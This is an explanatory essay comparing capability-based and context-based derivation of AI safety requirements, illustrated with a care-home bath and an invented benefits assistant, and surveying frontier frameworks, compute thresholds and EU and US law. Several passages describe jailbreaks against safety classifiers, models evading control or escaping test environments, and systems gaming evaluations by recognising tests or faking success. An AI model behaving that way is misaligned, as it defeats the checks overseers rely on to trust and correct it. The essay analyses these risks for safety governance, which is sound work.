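# Deriving AI safety requirements from deployment context or from model capabilities

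## What a safety requirement is, and two ways to derive one

A safety requirement for an AI system is a checkable statement of what the system, or the people running it, must or must not do to prevent a hazard or contain its effects. People who write these requirements can start from the model's capabilities, meaning the tasks it can perform in tests that aren't tied to a particular use. They can also start from the deployment context, meaning the users, affected people, data, tools, permissions, institution and sector around the model when it is in use. Some developers and laws already take the first approach by requiring added safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of measured ability. Sector rules, such as those for medical devices, take the second and apply to a product because of where people use it. The two approaches can produce different requirements for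 the same product, so the practical question is which one yields the requirements that prevent real failures.

### Harm, hazard, cause, safeguard, requirement

The vocabulary comes from safety engineering, and a bath in a care home illustrates it. In *Scalding and burning* (2024), the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns that many scalding accidents have been fatal, and that most happened during bathing or showering. The harm is the scald. The hazard is bath water above 44°C where a vulnerable person may get into it. One cause is that care homes may store water above 60°C and send it through the pipes above 50°C to control legionella, a bacterium that can cause severe pneumonia. The safeguard is a thermostatic mixing valve, which blends in cold water before the hot water reaches the bath. The requirement is that the water must not exceed 44°C where vulnerable people risk scalding during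 whole-body immersion, which anyone can check with a thermometer.

A hazard, unlike a harm, can occur without anyone getting hurt. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings. Bathwater at 55°C is a hazard even in an empty room, but it injures someone only if a bather is in it and cannot get out quickly. The handbook's own example is a nuclear power plant, where whether a release of radioactive material kills people depends on the wind and the distance to the closest city. Engineers control neither of these, but they do control the release, so the release is the hazard.

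The definition therefore depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary, the line around the parts that designers or operators can do something about. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a firm repairing a roof. Workers might fall from the roof's steep, bare edges, and the firm can put up fences there but not on the neighbour's house.

Hazards are also easy to confuse with their causes. For Leveson and Thomas, a hazard describes the state of the whole system, whatever brought it about, so "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" are causes. The distinction matters in the care home, where bath water can get too hot because a mixing valve has worn out or because nobody fitted one, and an electric shower can overheat when the water pressure changes. A manager who had written down "valve failure" as the hazard would have no reason to check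 the shower.

Requirements should also be kept separate from safeguards. The 44°C limit doesn't specify how to meet it, and Leveson and Thomas advise writing requirements this way because naming a solution too early can make people overlook a better one. Some ways of meeting the limit are still unacceptable. A care home could store its water at a lower temperature, but that might create a legionella problem, which is why HSE adds that precautions should not introduce other risks. Some requirements also apply to people rather than equipment, since somebody has to monitor the outlet temperatures and maintain the valves.

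None of this makes a bath free of danger. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What counts as tolerable depends on society's current values. The guide's definition of harm covers people's health, property and the environment, which is too narrow for AI systems. It doesn't easily cover a family that loses its income through a wrong decision, or a patient whose medical letter leaks. Leveson and Thomas instead use the term "loss", which can involve anything of value to the people with a stake in the system, including sensitive information. Rismani and colleagues apply this wider sense to AI, and "harm" has that meaning from here on. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (OECD, 2024) makes a similar distinction between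 what has happened and what might happen when AI accidents are reported, using "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential danger.

A safety requirement also differs from a statement of what the product is for. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, contrasts two requirements for a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car shall get into the appropriate lane for a turn, which it could do by cutting across a lorry. The safety requirement is that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

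Khlaaf objects that AI developers often treat system requirements as if they were safety requirements. On this view "value alignment", the aim of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values, is a system requirement, because it describes what somebody wants the system to do. Safety engineers also ask what harm follows when the system does exactly that. They still study failures, which Khlaaf defines as cases where a system can no longer perform a required function or stay within its specified limits. But a list of failures will omit any harm that occurs without one.

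### The model and the system around it

So far, "system" has referred to baths and cars. The word needs more care with AI, because people use "model" and "system" interchangeably, and the distinction between them separates the two starting points. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found about twice as many for "AI system" and related terms (83) as for "AI model" and related terms (43), and many of the definitions did not clearly separate the two.

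They themselves propose, for present-day neural networks only, that a model consists of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and an architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from the surroundings and returns outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

Sun and colleagues decide whether an element belongs to the model by asking whether it is a core component for producing outputs, whether training changes its parameters, and whether those parameters usually stay fixed after deployment. The model's weights meet all three criteria. A system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each user's input, has no trained parameters, so it falls outside the model. So does a retrieval database, which stores documents that the system searches for passages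 to give the model. Filters that screen inputs or outputs are harder to classify because some consist of hand-written rules and others have trained parameters of their own.

European law makes a similar distinction between models and systems. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but is not a system on its own; it needs further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies this to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it usually has some kind of interface.

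Two legal disputes that Sun and colleagues describe show why it can matter whether a problem lies in a model or in the application built on it. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model because it found that components they had added led the model to behave this way. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service but not the model, whose parameters may already have retained traces of the disputed data.

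### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the two starting points upstream and downstream safety. Upstream safety deals with what a general-purpose model can do, apart from any specific application. For example, it covers whether the model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Downstream safety deals with a product in the setting where it is used, as when engineers assess a self-driving car against the road layouts, speed limits and weather it will meet.

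Their example of a humanoid robot illustrates the difference. In a care home, the robot works among frail people, so the requirements include limits on the force it may apply. In a factory, the people to consider include maintenance staff, who need a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they work on it. The same robot, running the same model, can be used in both buildings. An upstream assessment of that model would be the same for both, because it would examine what the model can do at all, regardless of the building. Its results would also apply if the model were used in a hospital or a private kitchen.

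The distinction between upstream and downstream does not exactly match the one between model and system. A developer's test of a model connected to a web browser and a code editor is still upstream if it measures general ability rather than fitness for one job. One company can also be both the developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which puts it to a particular use. Under the EU AI Act, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system on the market, the obligations for models continue to apply alongside those for systems.

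### An invented example: a city's benefit-claims assistant

In this invented example, a city receives 40,000 benefit claims a year, about 160 each working day, and uses an assistant built on a general-purpose language model to help process them. The claimant fills in a form and uploads documents. The assistant reads them, compares them with the benefit rules and the city's earlier records, and writes to the claimant if something is missing. It then recommends that a caseworker approve, refuse or suspend the claim, and briefly gives its reasons. Suspending a claim stops or delays payment until somebody settles an open question. The caseworker can accept or overrule the recommendation, and no payment changes until the caseworker decides.

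| Part of the context | In the benefit-claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Data | Claim forms; payslips, bank statements, tenancy agreements and medical letters; records of earlier claims and payments; the benefit rules and the city's internal guidance |
| Tools and permissions | Can search the case file and the guidance, send messages to claimants without a caseworker's approval, and write recommendations into the case file; cannot change a payment |
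| Users | Caseworkers and their managers; claimants, when they answer the assistant's messages; the city staff who maintain its instructions and its links to other software |
| Affected people | Claimants, their children and others in the household; landlords waiting for rent; employers, former partners and other people whose details appear in the documents |
| Organisations | An outside company develops the model; the city is the deployer |

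In Sun and colleagues' terms, the model is the company's trained parameters and their architecture. The system also includes the city's instructions to the model, the store of guidance, the connection to the case files, the message function and the screen on which the caseworker reads the recommendation.

The terms from the bath example apply here too. Suppose the harm is that a mother with a valid claim loses a month's rent money. The hazard is that her claim is suspended over a payslip she doesn't know is missing. The cause might be a request sent to an old email address, and the worst-case condition is that she has no savings. A phone call from a caseworker would be one safeguard. The requirement could be that the city must not suspend a claim over a missing document unless the case file shows that the claimant received the request. An auditor could check that against the files.

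This story need not involve a failure in Khlaaf's sense. If the specification told the assistant to send a request to the address on file and recommend suspension after 14 days without a reply, the assistant did what the city had specified. Scale also matters, because if one recommendation in a hundred were wrong, caseworkers would get wrong advice on 400 claims a year.

Someone deriving requirements upstream would start by asking what the company's model can do regardless of who uses it, such as writing malicious software or misleading the people who supervise it. Someone working downstream would start with the letters the assistant sends in the benefits office, the records it opens and the recommendation it shows the caseworker.

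## Deriving requirements from a list of model capabilities

Developers who start from capabilities list the abilities that would make a model dangerous, decide how much of each is too much, and add safeguards when a model reaches that level. Several publish this procedure as a frontier AI safety framework, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI developers founded, the core of these frameworks is that the developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, sets out when and how it will test for them, and uses the results in decisions about developing or deploying the model.

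### One domain from threshold to safeguard

The developer first chooses capability domains, which are broad areas of ability such as weapons, hacking or escaping human control. In the domain of biological weapons, the harm is mass death from a deliberately released pathogen. The developer then describes a threat pathway, meaning the steps an attacker would have to complete to cause that harm. Most people who might want such a weapon lack the training to complete these steps, and a model that made up for this lack would remove that obstacle. The developer therefore looks for the ability to coach an amateur through the difficult steps, since knowing some biology is not a problem by itself.

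A threshold specifies the level of ability at which this concern applies. The Forum's example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this ability, the Forum suggests a threat simulation. Novices attempt a simulated version of the core steps with and without the model, and evaluators measure how much access to the model raises the success rate.

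Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 15 of another 50 succeed with it. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35 points. The developer also has to judge how much uplift counts as crossing the threshold. That depends on how much risk is tolerable, which a trial can't measure.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has matched protections to capabilities through the AI Safety Levels (ASL) in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It first applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it applied the level because it could no longer rule that out. It applied the same level to Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed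 with that decision but thought the process behind it was breaking down and could not be relied on for the next generation of models.

One of the main safeguards in this domain is a set of classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block material about chemical and biological weapons. Attackers try to get past them with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's protections. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the bounty's several hundred participants combined. Anthropic set this goal because future attackers might be more sophisticated than anyone the bounty could simulate. It met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons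 classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

That goal is checkable, as a safety requirement should be, but it sets a standard for the testers rather than the classifiers. A team could find more jailbreaks than several hundred outsiders and still miss many.

### The same route in law

Legislators who took this route had to say which models a law covers before anyone had tested them, so they used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this was convenient because progress came mainly from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scaling took large and growing quantities of chips and energy, which regulators could track. Regulators could also roughly predict what the next model would be able to do by using "scaling laws", which relate the size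 of a training run to the resulting performance.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of models in this category must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure and evaluate them, including by simulated attack.

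Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the law. Every signatory to its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the code, signatories also define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, so the developers' own thresholds become part of how they meet the law.

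California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a framework that includes their capability thresholds, and the state can fine them for not following it. Developers choose those thresholds, but the law defines the catastrophic risks that the framework must address. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI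 governance across the United States and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers less time to report incidents, as the payments-industry news site The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOPs, by presumption, and of models the Commission designates | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025; the Act gives the Commission enforcement powers from August 2026 |
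| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOPs, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Registration is open; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

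### Why start from capabilities

A general-purpose model has no single context to analyse. The company that supplies the city's benefit-claims assistant may sell the same model to hospitals, law firms and game studios, and next year's customers will find uses that nobody has thought of yet, which analysts can't study in advance. A test of what the model can do applies to all these uses, at least for harms that depend on the model's ability.

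People who misuse a model also choose their own context. The city could study its claims process carefully and would still never find a stranger in another country using the same model to plan an attack. Only the developer, or someone with similar access to the model, can investigate what that stranger could achieve.

The possibility of theft strengthens the argument, because a thief who copied a model's weights would not get the safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers and the city's instructions to the assistant. The developer therefore has to know what the model can do without those safeguards before deciding how well to protect the weights.

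Harm can also begin before any deployment context exists. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, criticises policies under which a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. Korzekwa objects that these policies assume harm happens mainly after release, when an advanced AI might gain influence outside its test environment, for example by copying itself over the internet, exploiting a hardware weakness or manipulating the people who work on it. In 2026, models did break out of test environments into real companies' systems.

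Korzekwa also objects that nobody can yet reliably evaluate the safety of a finished AI, because good behaviour under test may not carry over to use. In one experiment, a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In another, a researcher tested mutant digital organisms in a separate environment so that he could remove any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop reproducing whenever they met them.

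This second objection also weakens the capability route, because a threshold depends on the same kind of test. Success at a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may lack the ability, may have recognised the test, or may have the ability without the evaluators having found how to draw it out. One way to deal with this problem is to apply safeguards when the capability can't be ruled out, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, but the safeguards then depend on the evaluators' uncertainty as much as on their test results.

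Safety engineers would also dispute Korzekwa's picture of product safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Feakins and colleagues write that aerospace engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that firing birds at a propeller is only one step among many. They find that safety cases for frontier AI often argue instead that a model is safe because the developer found nothing wrong with it at deployment. Both they and Korzekwa object to relying on a test at the end. They regard this approach as a departure from good safety practice, whereas Korzekwa, who admits to not being an expert on real product safety rules, calls it "product safety".

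### Who chooses the domains

A framework sets out what to do with a domain that is already on the list, but it is less clear how domains get on the list. In the frameworks the Forum describes, developers choose the domains themselves, while the EU Code and SB 53 each supply a list. Both lists include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only the Code's includes harmful manipulation. A developer could therefore have to assess a model's ability to persuade people for Europe but not for California.

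*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes established risk management as starting with context. An organisation first defines the system, its intended use, its surroundings and the criteria for acceptable risk. Only after that does it identify sources of risk and possible events, analyse their likelihood and severity, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it if not. The paper concludes that emerging practice for frontier AI often departs from established frameworks or may even undermine them. It also notes that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose models and address narrow systems, so developers had no ready-made procedure to adopt.

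Feakins and colleagues also hold that safety work always begins by scoping the system and its context and identifying hazards. Some safety engineers go further and deny that safety is a property of a model at all. Even on the weaker view, a fixed list of domains replaces the search for hazards, and a danger unforeseen when the list was written gets no threshold, test or safeguard.

Analysing deployment contexts can't simply replace the list of capabilities, because the strongest reason for having a list is that developers don't know the contexts in which their models will be used. Developers could still examine contexts more systematically than most frameworks require. For example, a developer could analyse its own laboratory, where staff give models access to code and computers.

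### Thresholds that models slip under

Compute thresholds have become outdated quickly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported his explanation that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and not just more computation. He said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

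Some leading models may still be above the line despite the disclosure. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10²⁶. The original poster worried more broadly that agreements relying on monitoring large computing clusters will fail if dangerous models need less and less computation.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which would match the EU's. A lower threshold covers more of the capable models, but also more models that aren't especially capable. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a technology investor, argued that an Anthropic-drafted bill with this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt startups. A revenue test like the ones in California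 and New York would answer part of that objection, but it would not cover a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

Direct tests of capability avoid using computation as a stand-in, but outsiders often can't check them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. It found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR was able to ask the company more than two dozen questions, but most readers of a published framework can't do that.

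### The perplexity proposal

In late 2026 the leaders of OpenAI proposed a different measure. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of N tokens, log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is

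L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e to the power L, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki, of OpenAI, wants developers to adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki doesn't know what they will be and adds that developers may not be testing for them today. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that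 on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how smart AI gets, with safeguards required before each step up.

This reverses the procedure for biological weapons, in which the developer starts with a threat pathway and looks for a test that would reveal the dangerous ability. A perplexity limit isn't based on a threat pathway, so it could in principle guard against dangers missing from every list, but it doesn't identify which safeguard to build. It requires the developer to stop and learn to monitor the model better.

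Some such limit seemed urgent because pretraining loss had started to fall faster. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but saw three drawbacks. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code from feedback on its attempts. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127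 on a combined measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that in OpenAI's own data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, although they were almost three years apart and OpenAI had moved to reasoning models in between. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress of those years.

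The second drawback Kaplan lists is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns a probability of zero to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. They write that auditors would catch that trick, but that a subtler change to the training data might be hard to tell from an ordinary design decision.

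Comparing loss per token between companies can mislead even when nobody cheats. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 per token and the one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.56. Companies could avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

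As a third drawback, Kaplan expects developers under a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of these models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold, especially once developers could improve their models only in ways the limit allowed.

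These objections count against using perplexity alone, which Pachocki had not proposed. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance, although they would prefer a limit that also stopped companies from accumulating unused algorithms. Kaplan would track loss along with overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power.

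A combined capability score also has weaknesses. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, where one more point always means the same improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat. A threshold doesn't need equal units if it only has to show which of two models is more capable. A limit on how far AI may exceed human ability needs more than a ranking, because somebody must be able to say how large a gap is too large.

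### What the procedure gives the benefits office

Suppose the company behind the city's assistant applies this procedure using the four domains in the EU Code. It tests the model without considering benefit claims and adds safeguards for whatever it finds.

| Domain | Requirement the company might derive | Effect on the benefit-claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Classifiers must block help with making weapons | Almost none, unless a classifier wrongly blocks a chemical worker's medical letter |
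| Cyberattacks | The company must detect and stop attempts to use the model for hacking | Some protection for case files if an outsider turns the assistant against the city's computers |
| Loss of control | The company must test whether the model evades monitoring, and agents must leave a record of their actions | A log of the assistant's searches and messages, which the city could also use to investigate complaints |
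| Harmful manipulation | The company must test how far the model can change people's beliefs and choices | A general warning that caseworkers may give the assistant's reasons too much weight |

These requirements are worth having, and the city could not produce most of them itself, since it has no access to the weights and no staff who could run a weapons trial. But none of these requirements protects the mother whose claim the city suspends because its request for a payslip went to an old email address. Sending that email takes no dangerous ability. A simple program could have done it, and a more capable model would use the same wrong address if the case file contained no other.

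The harm is also far below the scale the procedure is designed to identify. If each wrongful suspension cost a household $1,000, it would take a million of them to reach SB 53's $1 billion threshold, even if lost rent counted as property damage. At 40,000 claims a year, the city would have to get every claim wrong for 25 years, and the law counts only damage from a single incident. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties on the company that develops the model, so the city would have none under either law.

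The company could add a domain for administrative work and test how accurately its model reads payslips. That might reduce wrong recommendations, and at 40,000 claims a year, a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% would spare 200 claimants. But the test wouldn't lead to the requirement for proof that the claimant received the request, because writing that requirement depends on knowing how the office sends its requests and what it does when nobody replies.

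## Deriving requirements from what the system touches in use

An analyst who starts from the deployment context first lists what the assistant touches in the benefits office. This list, called a context inventory, covers the data the assistant reads and writes, the decisions it influences and whether anyone can undo them, its tools and permissions, the people who use it or are affected by it, the legal duties of the sector, and likely changes in use. For each entry, the analyst asks what the city or its supplier must do or avoid.

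### An inventory for the benefits office

In *Beyond Safe Models*, the social scientist Terren (2025) suggests asking where an AI system operates, who uses it, for what purpose and under what oversight. Terren also asks what the organisation rewards and whether it can cope when something goes wrong. The EU AI Act puts a multinational with its own lawyers and audit procedures in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform with an off-the-shelf tool, though the two differ greatly. The inventory below therefore includes staffing and targets, which a description of the software would omit.

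| Field | Entry for the benefit-claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Data read | Claim forms and uploaded documents, including medical letters; earlier claims and payments; the contact details on file; benefit rules and guidance |
| Data written | Messages to claimants; a recommendation with reasons, which stays in the case file and may influence later decisions |
| Decisions about people | Approve, refuse or suspend a claim; a caseworker decides after seeing the recommendation |
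| Reversibility | The city can restart a payment and pay the arrears, but cannot restore a lost tenancy or recall a medical detail sent to the wrong person |
| Tools and permissions | Searches the case file and the guidance; sends messages without approval; writes recommendations; cannot change a payment |
| Users | Eight caseworkers, who each handle about 20 claims a day; managers with a target for processing time |
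| Affected people | Claimants, some with no savings or little command of the language; their households and landlords |
| Sector duties | Benefit law, including rights to reasons and appeal; data protection law, with extra conditions for health data; the EU AI Act |
| Expected change | New benefit rules every year; a new model from the supplier; pressure to approve easy claims without a caseworker; use in recovering overpayments |

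The analyst should take the permissions from the software's settings, since a sales description may be out of date, and should watch caseworkers to learn how long they spend on each claim. Reversibility needs particular care because the city and the claimant see it differently. A suspension disappears from the city's records once the city pays the arrears, but the claimant may have borrowed at high interest in the meantime.

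Some entries lead almost directly to a requirement. The assistant can write to claimants without approval, so the city could limit unapproved messages to requests for documents and require a caseworker to approve any message that announces a decision. The assistant also reads medical letters, so the city could block its access to them for benefits that don't depend on health. An auditor could check both rules, and both would make sense for a weak model as well as a strong one.

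### Uses that EU law prohibits or calls high-risk

Besides its duties for general-purpose models, the EU AI Act contains rules that depend on use. Article 5 prohibits some uses, including building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons, and social scoring. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics over time and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. If the city gave the assistant each claimant's library fines and let it mark down claims because of them, the city might break this rule whichever model it used.

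These prohibitions have applied since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026 to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A supplier breaks the new rules if it intends the system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for this purpose. Legislators added that the rules should not stop suppliers from developing the technical ability to generate images, so the prohibitions depend on purpose and safeguards.

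Besides its prohibitions, the Act defines a larger group of "high-risk" systems, which are legal but carry extra duties. Some are products, such as medical devices, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under laws listed in Annex I. The others appear in Annex III, a list of specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

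Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do no more than perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for a later assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. A supplier that relies on it must write down its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database.

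The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. Systems in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If the city is using its assistant in December 2026 and does not change the design, it could process about 146,000 more claims before these duties apply. Benefit law and data protection law apply throughout.

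### From one entry on the list to requirements

The relevant entry is point 5(a) of Annex III. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises it as covering AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The assistant evaluates eligibility when it makes recommendations on claims.

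The city might argue that the assistant only does preparatory work for a caseworker. That could work for a tool that only checked whether a form had a payslip attached. It is much harder to argue for one that recommends refusal, and the assistant probably also profiles people, since European data protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's economic situation as profiling. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidance treats human involvement, such as the caseworker's signature, as irrelevant to classification because it changes neither the purpose nor the area of use. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status.

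Most of those duties fall on the "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the city itself built the assistant from the company's model, it could be both provider and deployer.

| Part of the Act | What it would mean for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | The provider identifies foreseeable risks to claimants' health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them and tests the result |
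| Article 10, data | The provider examines training and test data for gaps and bias, for example too few self-employed claimants |
| Articles 11 to 13, documents and records | The provider documents the design, builds in automatic logs, and tells the city how accurate the assistant is and where it fails |
| Article 14, human oversight | Caseworkers can overrule a recommendation, and the design helps them stay aware that people tend to trust automated advice too much |
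| Article 15, accuracy and security | The assistant performs at a suitable and consistent level, and resists errors and attacks |
| Article 26, deployer's duties | The city assigns trained people to oversight, monitors the assistant, keeps logs for at least six months and tells claimants that it uses the assistant |
| Article 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | Before first use, the city describes its process, the groups affected, the risks to them, its oversight and its arrangements for complaints |

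The impact assessment resembles the inventory, and the city must update the assessment if the facts change. Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, this approach also places duties on the organisation that makes decisions about people's rent.

Still, few of the duties are as definite as a 44°C limit on bath water. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number, so somebody has to decide whether wrong advice on 400 claims a year is acceptable. Claimants can ask for an explanation of a decision, but Terren criticises the Act for giving them no clear right to overturn the decision. In the benefits office, that right would have to come from benefit law.

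### Whether safety belongs to the model

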